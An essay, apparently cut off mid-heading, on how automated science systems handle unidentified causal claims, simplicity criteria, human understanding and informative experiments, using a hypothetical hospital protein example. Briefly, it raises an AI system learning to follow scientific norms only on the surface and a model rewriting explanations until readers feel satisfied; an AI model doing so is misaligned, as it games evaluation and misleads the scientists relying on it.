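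Narrowing the range requires stronger assumptions, which give sharper conclusions that people have less reason to believe. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he adds that researchers who disagree about strong assumptions can use weaker ones to find what they agree on.

Election polls show how much an estimate can depend on an assumption. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss a May 2024 poll in which fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 percent of those respondents supported Donald Trump. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. The usual estimate of 54.4 percent comes from assuming that people who do not answer polls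 have the same preferences as people who do.

Bounds can also hide useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can have the same bounds for the average effect even though only one contains good evidence that a particular group benefits. It recommends reporting the estimate for that group alongside the bounds.

### Proxies and the mechanisms behind them

The hospital at least measured the protein itself. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that automated discovery usually starts from proxies, which are measurements associated with the things that drive a process. Scientists rarely observe those things themselves. Gregor Mendel, for example, saw the shape and colour of peas rather than their genes.

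Proxies can predict well and still support a false theory. In the nineteenth century, many physicians blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air. Foul smells, swamps and sewage did predict disease, and cleaning them up often improved health. But dirty surroundings also expose people to microbes, so the same observations fitted the germ theory. Scientists distinguished the two theories using new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons of households with different water supplies and experiments with cultured microbes.

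McCormick defines the set of compatible mechanisms as every combination of an underlying process and a way of measuring it that would produce the observed distribution of proxies. The set is large even in an easy case, where each proxy reflects a single driver and loses no information about it, because the proxies don't determine the driver's scale. One researcher might describe the driver as S and another as log S, and both will fit the data equally well if each adjusts the measurement model to match. They may still disagree about whether two causes add or multiply.

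Having more variables can make the disagreement harder to notice. McCormick simulated 20 measurements, two of them nearly identical, and trained 22 models of three types to predict an outcome from them. All the models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when McCormick changed one of the two near-identical measurements and held the other fixed, the models gave very different predictions. The training data contained almost no cases where those two measurements differed much, so a model could predict anything for such cases without losing accuracy.

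McCormick also proves a limit on any system that gives a single answer. Suppose that two compatible mechanisms, such as models A and B, give different answers to a question. Because they produce the same data with the same probabilities, the system has the same chance p of giving A's answer whichever is true. If A is true, the system is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if B is true, it is wrong with probability at least p. The worst-case error rate is therefore at least one half, no matter how much data the system has. Chen and colleagues' result about ideas that always appear together in a program search follows from the same reasoning.

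This is a worst-case result, and somebody who finds hidden infections implausible might give model A a 90 percent probability. That may be reasonable, but the hospital's records are exactly as probable under B as under A, so by Bayes's rule they don't change the odds. The proof also treats every answer as either right or wrong. If all the compatible effects were between 0.38 and 0.42, an answer of 0.4 could still count as an error, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a physician. In practice, it matters how far apart the compatible answers are.

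### Narrative collapse

Language models add a problem that McCormick calls narrative collapse. When several mechanisms fit the evidence, the model produces a single account, which readers will naturally take to be better established than it is. In the hospital example, a language model could write a convincing explanation of how the protein damages tissue, and another of how the infection does. Human scientists also settle on one story too early, but language models make such stories quick and easy to produce.

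According to McCormick, a list of possible factors avoids narrative collapse only if it makes clear which explanations exclude each other, what each one assumes, and what evidence would distinguish them. Long conversations may make the problem worse, because later answers tend to build on an explanation the model has already given. McCormick considers it an open empirical question how often this happens in current systems.

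A simulation of Mendel's peas shows how evidence can fail to identify an answer. Mendel crossed plants with round yellow peas and plants with wrinkled green ones, and the first generation had only round yellow peas. When he crossed those plants with each other, he got round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance explains this ratio, but so does a rival theory in which the parents have no effect and each pea has a 3 in 4 chance of being round and a separate 3 in 4 chance of being yellow. A researcher can test the two theories by crossing a first-generation plant with a wrinkled green one. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rival theory predicts 9:3:3:1 again.

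McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on 6,000 simulated offspring of round yellow pairs, without labels for the type of cross. Another 60 learned from four labelled types of cross, including round yellow with wrinkled green, with 1,200 offspring each. The networks in each set differed only in their random seeds. McCormick then had every network predict the probabilities of the four offspring types when a round yellow plant is crossed with a wrinkled green one. To measure disagreement within each set, McCormick added up the absolute differences between each network's four probabilities and the set's mean probabilities, then averaged these totals across the networks.

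| Networks compared | Disagreement without labelled crosses | Disagreement with labelled crosses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Those with nearly the best held-out accuracy | 0.095 | 0.029 |

So networks that predicted equally well on held-out data disagreed much more about the new cross when they had learned without the labelled crosses. The improvement can't all be attributed to the labels, because the networks that had them also had examples of the new cross, while the others had never seen a wrinkled green parent. The simulation is therefore best read as a test of the whole experimental design. This fits McCormick's argument that the choice of what data to collect is part of what identifies an answer.

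### Whether calibration or more data would help

Two common ways of measuring uncertainty would miss this problem, although one reply to McCormick is that it is ordinary uncertainty, which machine learning methods can already measure. The first is to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, and the hospital system's forecasts are perfectly calibrated under both model A and model B. The second is to train many models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In the hospital, with enough data, they would all agree on 80 and 40 percent.

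The pea networks show that models can largely agree and still be wrong. Without the labelled crosses, the most accurate networks gave round yellow offspring an average probability of nearly one half, when the right answer was one quarter. On McCormick's scale for disagreement, their average answer was off by roughly 0.5, about five times as much as they differed from one another. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement does not show that the data are enough to answer a question.

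McCormick thinks larger datasets can help reveal the true mechanism if they include new environments, interventions, or measurements closer to the underlying causes. Any of these can rule out some of the mechanisms compatible with the existing data, but more records of the same kind cannot. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about surveys, where recruiting more people at the same response rate still leaves out those who never respond.

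Recording more variables about each person is not a reliable solution. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that as researchers record more background variables, they can be more confident that those variables capture any difference between the people they observe and the people they miss. Manski replied that this is true in some settings but has no general basis. The inflammation example supports Manski, because the simple comparison gives the right answer and adjusting for the extra variable makes it wrong.

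Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current AI will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. The machine-learning methods they reviewed mostly fill gaps by assuming that missing data resemble the observed data, and they found none that used weaker assumptions to produce a range. This argument is less secure than the mathematical one. No improvement in AI will make it possible to tell from the hospital's records which of the two models is right, but a system can easily compute Manski's bounds if its builders ask for them. It may also be able to get experimental data, as the yeast laboratory at Chalmers did when its robots added lysine to the cultures.

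### Whether the standard is too strict

A more serious objection, which McCormick accepts, is that useful science often proceeds without identification. Scientists can rule out some explanations, put bounds on an effect, or find evidence that makes one account more likely, and people may have good reasons to act on such results. Cities that cleaned up their sewage because of the miasma theory were right to do so. McCormick's requirement applies only when somebody claims to have found a general mechanism that would hold up under intervention. That person should either report the alternatives that remain or state the assumptions that identify the mechanism, including any preference for the simplest alternative.

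A claim can be useful without identifying everything about a mechanism. If every mechanism compatible with the evidence implies that lowering the protein prevents at least 100 illnesses, a physician can rely on that result even if biochemists still disagree about the details.

People can also make decisions when an effect is only partially identified, although they may disagree about how. Consider a free drug that lowers the protein and has no side effects. Of the 500 patients in the high group, 400 are ill. Without assumptions, the number who would be ill after taking the drug could be anything from 0 to 500. Dominitz and Manski describe two standard rules for choosing. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. That means withholding the drug, since 400 ill patients are better than 500. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall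 from the best choice. That means giving the drug, since giving it could cause at most 100 extra illnesses, while withholding it could fail to prevent up to 400. Both rules are reasonable, and people who prefer different ones will not settle their disagreement by collecting more of the same records.

A randomized trial would help them far more. When chance decides who gets a high protein level, the infection is equally common in both groups, apart from random variation, and a simple comparison identifies the effect. Some patients drop out of real trials, but these trials can still narrow the range a great deal. Suppose a large trial lost a tenth of the patients in each group, and the remaining patients had illness rates of 80 and 40 percent. Even if nothing is known about the patients who left, the effect would be between 0.26 and 0.46, which would rule out model B.

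## The case for good explanations and human understanding

If the hospital ran a trial and found that lowering the protein prevents illness, physicians would still want to know why. An explanation would help them judge whether the treatment should work in children, or against a related disease, without a new trial each time. It would also give biochemists an idea of what to study next. On this view, an automated science system has not finished its job until it produces a good theory that people understand.

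### What makes a theory good

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the data about equally well. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five features that scientists look for in a theory. A good theory is accurate, so its consequences agree with existing observations. It is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, explaining much more than the facts its inventor had in mind. It is simple, in that it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated. And it is fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to connections they had missed.

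Scientists can agree on this list and still disagree about a theory. Copernicus's system, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency counted against Copernicus, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Simplicity favoured him in only one sense. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. That simplicity mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, although Kuhn thought most astronomers would more naturally have cared about ease of computation.

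A programmer who wants a system to maximize these virtues has to combine them somehow. Rankings alone may not be enough, as this example shows:

| Virtue | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
| Simplicity | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 1 |
| Scope | Theory 3 | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |

Theory 1 beats theory 2 on two of the three virtues, theory 2 beats theory 3 on two, and theory 3 beats theory 1 on two, so counting virtues doesn't pick a best theory. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued that the problem is general, using the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting with virtues in place of voters. With three or more theories, no rule can always combine the separate rankings into an overall one while meeting a few reasonable conditions, such as that no single virtue settles every comparison and that the order of two theories doesn't depend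 on where a third one ranks. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* defends Kuhn against this argument by appealing to the role he gave to subjective judgement. A programmer can also avoid the theorem, because it applies only to rankings. A system that measures each virtue on a numerical scale can add up the scores, provided somebody decides how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth.

Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, expanded the list to twelve virtues in four classes:

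| Class | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Evidential | Accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth |
| Coherential | Internal consistency, internal coherence, coherence with other well-supported beliefs |
| Aesthetic | Beauty, simplicity, unification |
| Diachronic (apparent only over time) | Durability, fruitfulness, applicability |

This classification separates fitting the evidence from naming a plausible cause. The theory of continental drift fitted the matching coastlines and fossils of different continents decades before anybody knew of a force that could move continents. Geologists accepted an updated version in the late 1960s because of new magnetic and seafloor evidence, and an adequate mechanism came later. Explanatory depth, another of Keas's evidential virtues, partly depends on how many what-if questions a theory can answer. Galileo's law describes how things fall near the earth's surface.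 Newton's theory also predicts how they would fall from any height, or if the earth had a different mass. Someone who wants identified causal claims would value this depth too, since asking what would happen if the mass changed is asking about an intervention.

Keas regards the virtues as signs that a theory is probably true or worth accepting. *Theoretical virtues, truth and the epistemic aim of scientific theorizing* makes virtuous theories the goal, arguing that people who think science aims at truth should accept this goal as well. This goal has a practical appeal for programmers because they can write code that scores a theory on some of the virtues, but not on its truth. Of these virtues, statisticians have worked hardest to measure simplicity.

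### Simplicity as a number

Statisticians use several formulas to weigh a model's fit against its complexity. Two of the best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and n is the number of cases. L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. A better fit lowers the score, each extra parameter raises it, and the model with the lowest score is chosen.

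The first formula, which Hirotugu Akaike designed in the 1970s, is meant to find the model that will best predict new data from the same source. Adding a useless parameter lets a model fit some of the noise in its training data, which improves its fit there by about 1 on this scale and worsens its fit to new data by about 1. The formula adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter to make up the difference.

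Gideon Schwarz's 1978 Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over its possible parameter values. If the true model is one of the candidates, a researcher who uses BIC will almost certainly select it given enough data.

A third approach, minimum description length, treats a good theory as a way of compressing data:

description length = bits to state the theory + bits to state the data with the theory's help

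A long table of a falling ball's positions can be shortened to a formula and a list of small errors. For standard statistical models and a large sample of n observations, choosing the shortest total description usually selects nearly the same model as BIC, because stating each parameter to a useful precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Description length also works for formulas and computer programs without a fixed list of parameters.

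AIC and BIC can disagree, for example on the equation y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise when b₂ is 0.1 and the noise variance is known to be 1. Adding x₂ improves the fit term by 1 + 0.01n on average.

| Cases (n) | Average gain in fit from adding x₂ | AIC penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2 | 6.9 |

At 100 cases, the gain equals the AIC penalty, and the true and false models predict equally well. At 200 cases, the true model predicts slightly better and its AIC is lower on average, but its BIC is still higher. In any one sample of 200, a researcher would select the true model about half the time using AIC and about one time in five using BIC. BIC's stricter penalty helps when x₂ has no effect. A researcher using AIC would then include x₂ in about 16 percent of samples, however large, while one using BIC would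 make this mistake less often as the sample grows.

If x₂ is a drug with a small benefit, a system that minimizes BIC will usually leave it out of an equation fitted to data from 200 patients. The builders have to decide whether leaving out a drug that helps slightly is worse than including one that does nothing.

### Why simplicity helps prediction

Philosophers had long thought that recognizing simplicity took deep insight. According to *Simplicity in Model Selection*, it was "quite a revelation" when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1994 that statisticians had already built simplicity into mechanical rules.

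Forster and Sober asked why scientists usually prefer a smooth curve that misses some data points to a bumpier one that passes through them all. The reason is overfitting, which gets worse as a family of curves gains adjustable parameters. Akaike had already worked out how large this effect is on average. So a scientist who wants accurate predictions has a reason to prefer simpler families of curves, even in a complicated world. The argument assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old.

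Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reports that most philosophers now think the argument has limited reach. AIC does not explain, for instance, why it was rational to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy. But he defends a related argument about programs that learn to classify things, such as photographs of fish. The program picks a rule from some set of possible rules, and with high probability,

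true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + gap

The gap is larger for more flexible sets of rules and smaller when there are more training cases. A set of rules is more flexible if it can fit more of the possible ways to label the data. For example, suppose three points on a page, not in a line, are each labelled "bass" or "not bass". A straight line can separate the two labels however they are assigned. With four points, no straight line can separate some labellings, but a curve with enough bends could separate any labelling of any number of points. If the program can choose such curves, it will make no errors on the training data whether or not it has learned anything about fish.

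Sterkenburg concludes that a researcher who wants trustworthy training scores has to accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity. This holds even if the truth is complicated, because a simple set of rules will then probably do badly on the training data, and the researcher will know to try a richer one.

Deep neural networks complicate this picture, because many are flexible enough to memorize their training data yet still predict well. One common explanation is that training tends to produce simple functions even when the network could represent complicated ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers whether this preference helps only in some fields. Photographs, for instance, have a particular structure that other data may lack. If so, researchers would have to find out field by field whether to prefer simplicity, smoothness or something else.

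### Whether simpler theories are more likely to be true

Some people make the stronger claim that simplicity is a sign of truth. King gives a Bayesian argument for it. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads in six of ten flips. The simpler hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. The second hypothesis can fit slightly better, because a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads would produce this exact sequence with a probability of 0.0012, compared with 0.0010 for a fair coin. But that hypothesis also allows for coins that nearly always land the same way. Averaged over all possible biases, the probability is only 0.0004, so the result is more than twice as probable if the coin is fair.

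The argument favors hypotheses that make narrow, correct predictions. It helps less when comparing two equations that look simple in different ways because, as King notes, how simple an equation looks depends on how people write it. The unit circle is r = 1 in polar coordinates and x² + y² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates. Description length has the same weakness, since the number of bits needed to state a theory depends on the language used.

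In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski writes that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who accepted that scientists choose between equally well-supported hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, and admitted that the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". Simple theories have a mixed record. In 1998, two teams of astronomers set out to measure how quickly the universe's expansion was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unknown Unknowns* that the model that failed had no cosmological constant, which physicists then added to account for the acceleration.

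The Bayesian argument also requires hypotheses that assign different probabilities to the data. Models A and B of the thousand patients fit the records equally well. In A, where the protein causes the illness, a researcher has to estimate three numbers: how many patients have high protein, and how often patients with and without it become ill. In B, where an infection causes both, the researcher has to estimate five: how common the infection is, how often patients with and without it have high protein, and how often each of those groups becomes ill. By this count, A's AIC is lower by 4 and its BIC by 13.8. Statisticians often treat a BIC difference above 10 as very strong evidence, but this difference comes entirely from the penalty for B's two extra parameters, and the usual derivation of BIC does not cover models with hidden variables like the infection.

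In model C, the illness raises the protein. This model also needs three numbers: how many patients are ill, how often ill patients have high protein, and how often healthy patients do. It fits the records exactly and has the same AIC and BIC as model A, but in model C, lowering the protein would not prevent any illness.

McCormick accepts that a preference for simplicity often works well, but says that in a case like this it "is itself an identifying assumption". A researcher who reports the simplest mechanism should say how they measured simplicity, which other mechanisms would remain without that preference, and what evidence could tell them apart. For the hospital, that would mean reporting that model A was chosen because it had the fewest parameters, that B and C also fit, and that a trial could show whether lowering the protein helps.

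### What an oracle would leave out

People who care about explanation usually want more than a theory with a good score. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe an imaginary oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. This oracle would be far more capable than the hospital's predictor. It could predict the results of experiments nobody had run, so the objection that its causal claims are not identified would no longer apply. Krenn and Champion think scientists would still be dissatisfied, because they would want to understand how the oracle reached its answers.

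It is hard to say what understanding adds. Krenn and Champion rely on a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005. By this criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognize "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who has only a table of pressures has to look up every new case.

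The criterion defines understanding by what people can do with a theory, so it does not depend on whether they feel they understand it. It also suggests why the oracle would not be enough. A chemist with the oracle but no theory could ask about any reaction, but would have little idea which of the countless possible reactions to ask about.

Krenn's group designs quantum optics experiments by computer, and its programs have found arrangements that no physicist had thought of. The physicists usually needed weeks to work out why one worked. After reading de Regt, they built a program called Theseus, introduced in 2021. It represents an experiment as a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines, and then removes whatever the experiment doesn't need. The physicists can often understand what remains immediately. In one case they asked for a way to produce a certain kind of entanglement between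 simple quantum systems, saw in the graph why the solution worked, and extended the idea themselves to more complex systems.

Theseus uses simplicity only to make its designs easier to learn from, which avoids most of the objections to simplicity. Physicists can check by calculation whether a design does what they asked for, so they don't have to treat its simplicity as evidence that it works.

Krenn and two colleagues also used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and the software found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the ones people had designed. The researchers could calculate how each design would perform, but after analysing them for half a year, they still couldn't see the general idea that made them work.

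Krenn and Champion want philosophers and computer scientists to turn understanding, curiosity, interest and similar aims into objectives that software can compute. Their example is IBM's Chef Watson, which scored recipes for predicted pleasantness and for novelty, measured as Bayesian surprise, and found many that chefs judged both pleasant and novel. Scientific aims have proved harder to compute. More than a hundred research group leaders have rated over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas for Krenn's group, which still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. De Regt's criterion is hard to apply to a machine because everything a computer does is calculation. Krenn and Champion therefore prefer to test whether a machine can teach its ideas to a person, but they concede that such tests can't be run on a large scale. They propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain other systems' discoveries,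 draw diagrams and set exercises to check whether the student had understood.

### Five norms for scientific AI

Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, also want builders to replace predictive accuracy with something closer to the aims of science. They propose five norms, drawing on Kuhn, Keas and other philosophers. The last column of this table applies them to the claim that lowering the protein prevents illness:

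| Norm | What a system should do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Connect each claim to evidence and prior knowledge by a chain of inference | List the records and assumptions behind the claim |
| Coherence | Be consistent with itself and with established findings, or point out the conflict | Mention any study in which lowering the protein did nothing |
| Verifiability | Produce claims that people can check against nature | Describe a trial that could refute the claim |
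| Calibration | State its uncertainty accurately | Report an effect between −0.3 and 0.7 if it makes no assumptions |
| Intelligibility | Show what drives a result, how changes would alter it and where it stops applying | Explain which patients should benefit, and why |

The list omits simplicity and scope. Its norms mostly concern whether other people can examine a claim. This reflects Thais and colleagues' view that science is a collective activity which aims at human understanding and is reliable because scientists criticize and repeat each other's work. They say that AlphaFold provides valuable knowledge but doesn't achieve that aim, since it doesn't show why proteins fold as they do. Even a perfect oracle "would not actually be doing science". It could not raise new questions or settle matters that depend on people's values, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a missed discovery.

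Thais and colleagues suggest two ways to train systems to follow the norms. A developer could write the norms down as principles and have a language model use them to criticize and revise its own answers, or could reward each sound step in the model's reasoning rather than only a correct final answer. Both are proposals, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might learn to comply only on the surface. Rewarding steps is also harder in science than in mathematics or programming, where software can often check the work.

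A system could follow most of these norms and still make an unidentified claim. It could argue for model A by citing the hospital's records, agreeing with the textbooks, and explaining clearly how the protein harms patients. Its forecasts of illness could also be perfectly calibrated. Nobody would discover the problem unless the system applied calibration to the causal effect itself or somebody ran the trial.

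### Feeling that one understands

Intelligibility has its own risk because people are poor judges of how much they understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews experiments on this. In one, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, although they had learned nothing about how it works. Other studies found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake access to information for knowledge, and that students who answer test questions with AI assistance overestimate what they know.

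Messeri and Crockett worry about a future in which "we produce more but understand less", and they describe three illusions that AI could encourage among scientists. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist with an accurate model of something believes they understand it better than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that a tool has no point of view, or includes everyone's, when its training data and developers have given it a particular one.

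Much of this evidence comes from students and the general public, so it is less certain how often AI tools mislead working scientists in these ways. But the first illusion is a serious problem for using human understanding as an objective. If builders measured understanding by asking scientists whether an explanation made sense, they could end up with a system that is good at producing the feeling of understanding. De Regt's criterion suggests a better test, in which scientists have to say what would happen in a case they had not seen before, without the explanation or the system's help.

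### Discovery before comprehension

The opposing view is that a machine can make a discovery without understanding it, and that science can proceed before people understand it either. Duede and Friedman defend the first claim in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. Some philosophers hold that a discoverer must be competent in the field, be aware of the limits of that competence, or know the subject broadly. In reply, Duede and Friedman cite Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year PhD student. She noticed a faint, regular signal on the chart from a new radio telescope. At first she could not explain it or tell whether it mattered, but she kept collecting data and took them to her supervisor.

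Duede and Friedman propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know or closes one. Bell Burnell's discovery revealed a gap. The Chinese farmers who found pieces of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not make a discovery in this sense, because the find was accidental and it was archaeologists who worked out what the pieces were.

Their main AI example is a system built around a language model that searched for better ways to pack items into bins when each item must be placed before the next arrives. A standard method puts each item where it leaves the least empty space. As in ERA, the language model rewrote promising programs and other software scored the results, for about a million rounds. The winning program packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. The system could find that idea without anyone understanding it, though people can now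 follow it.

Duede and Friedman are arguing about who or what deserves credit for a discovery, and they agree that the human capacities AI lacks are still important in science. Thais and colleagues could accept that the packing method is useful and still say that the system was not doing science. Some of this disagreement is about words, but the practical question is what people lose if they use a result before understanding it.

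People lose little by not understanding a result if they have another way of checking it. Software can count the bins that a packing method uses, and other astronomers can point a telescope at the same patch of sky. A new detector design has to pass the same calculations whether or not anybody understands the idea behind it. Requiring people to understand such results before using them would delay the benefits, perhaps for a long time. Understanding matters more when no independent check is available. For example, a physician who knows the proposed mechanism may notice that it conflicts with something else they know.

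Understanding could also be worth having for its own sake. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about systems that search through more theories than people could. Their system, Denario, identified hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a known defect. But they say the central aim of science is to understand nature, and they worry that scientists who hand over the difficult thinking will lose the ability to do it. Anyone who shares that aim has a reason to want explanations even from a system that is always right, though people who mainly want cures may reasonably prefer to put the effort into testing more treatments.

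### Whether a satisfying explanation is evidence

A satisfying explanation is evidence of truth only if true explanations are more likely to be satisfying than false ones. Suppose physicians find 60 percent of true explanations satisfying, and 20 percent of false ones. When an explanation satisfies them, the odds that it is true should triple. But if a language model rewrites every explanation until the physicians are satisfied, false explanations will satisfy them as often as true ones, and their satisfaction will no longer affect the odds.

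Human preferences may be a poor guide even without such a system. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad, reductive and quantitative. Kuhn's list also includes simplicity and breadth, and scientists may have learned to value them because such theories have often succeeded. But people with no scientific training also have this preference, and people can feel they understand something when they don't.

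Some virtues are better evidence than others because they draw on more facts. If separate studies had shown that the infection raises the protein, model B would fit better with what biologists know, and those studies would be a reason to take it more seriously. Explanatory depth helps in a different way, since a theory that answers more what-if questions gives researchers more chances to prove it wrong. For example, an account of how the protein damages tissue might imply that patients born without the tissue's receptor for it should stay healthy even when their protein levels are high. The hospital could look for such patients.

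## The case for informative experiments and attempted refutation

If patients with high protein levels fell ill just as often when they were born without the receptor, biochemists would have to revise or drop the tissue-damage account. Some people think automated science systems should prioritize tests like this. They would score a system by how much it learns from each experiment, or by how hard it has tried to refute its own claims, and give it no credit for confirming what every candidate explanation already predicts.

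### What an experiment can teach

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to score experiments in 1956. As *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains, he had in mind researchers who simply want to learn about a phenomenon. The researcher gives each hypothesis a probability and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Two hypotheses at even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula:

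expected information gain = average of log₂ [P(result | hypothesis) / P(result)]

The average covers every combination of hypothesis and result, weighted by its probability.

Suppose the hospital's researchers give even odds to model A, in which the protein causes the illness, and model B, in which an infection causes both. They are considering a trial of a drug that lowers the protein. Trials sometimes miss real effects and sometimes find false ones, so this one would come out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Overall, a positive result has a probability of 0.5, and the expected information gain is

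0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A positive result would raise the probability of model A from 50 to 90 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 10 percent.

The researchers could instead collect the records of another million patients. Both models predict the same illness rates in those records, so the ratio in the formula is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the expected information gain is 0. A system trained for predictive accuracy could forecast those rates almost perfectly and score highly.

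Bayesian surprise measures how far a particular result has moved the probabilities. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior (the probabilities after the result) from the prior (the probabilities before it):

surprise = Σ P(hypothesis | result) × log₂ [P(hypothesis | result) / P(hypothesis)]

Averaged over the possible results, surprise equals expected information gain. Both depend on what the researcher believed beforehand, as the same trial shows:

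| Initial probability of model A | Surprise if positive (bits) | Surprise if negative (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A negative result in the second row would leave the researcher at even odds, less certain than before. It still has the highest surprise in the table because it overturns a confident belief. In the third row, a system that assigned model A a 99 percent probability would predict almost no information gain from the trial and would probably spend its budget elsewhere, although the hospital's records don't justify that probability.

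### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that scientists should look for those observations. No number of successful predictions can prove a general law, but a reliable observation that contradicts the law can refute it. Popper thought scientists should judge a theory by how well it survives serious attempts at refutation, though he denied that surviving them made the theory probable.

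Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, developed this idea into a standard for evidence, which she calls severe testing. Data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The claim that the protein causes the illness passes a test on held-out records, but it would pass just as easily if model B were true, so the test is not severe. The claim would fail the trial with probability 0.9 if model B were true.

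That figure is the same in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on anyone's initial beliefs. This is an advantage when a language model supplies the beliefs. But someone still has to know how often the test gives the wrong answer. Severity also doesn't show which claims are worth testing, so a system could keep running severe tests of trivial claims indefinitely.

### Searching for surprises

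*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), that uses Bayesian surprise to decide what to investigate. The system starts with a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and other language-model agents write code to test it on the data.

The system estimates probabilities by asking a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test results and then with them. Suppose 2 answers out of 10 are "true" beforehand and 9 out of 10 afterwards. The system adds these counts to a flat starting distribution, which puts the average probability at 3/12, or 0.25, before the test and at 12/22, or about 0.55, after it. The average has crossed one half, so the finding counts as a surprise. As in ERA, a tree search then decides which branches to extend, here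 mainly by how often they have produced surprises.

AutoDiscovery measures surprise by how much a language model's answers change. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed with about 67 percent of its surprises. They agreed with only 11 percent when the search instead maximized the model's direct answer to whether a finding was surprising.

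Although AutoDiscovery was better at finding unexpected results, the choice of objective made almost no difference to how interesting or useful the same people rated the findings. Average ratings across four objectives ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) describes how ten student teams at the University of Washington tried the system on materials science. One team got a promising lead that routine tests of lithium batteries may wear the batteries out. The evidence is a correlation, which could also arise if, for instance, heavily worn batteries are tested more often, so a controlled experiment would be needed to confirm the lead.

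### Whose surprise it is

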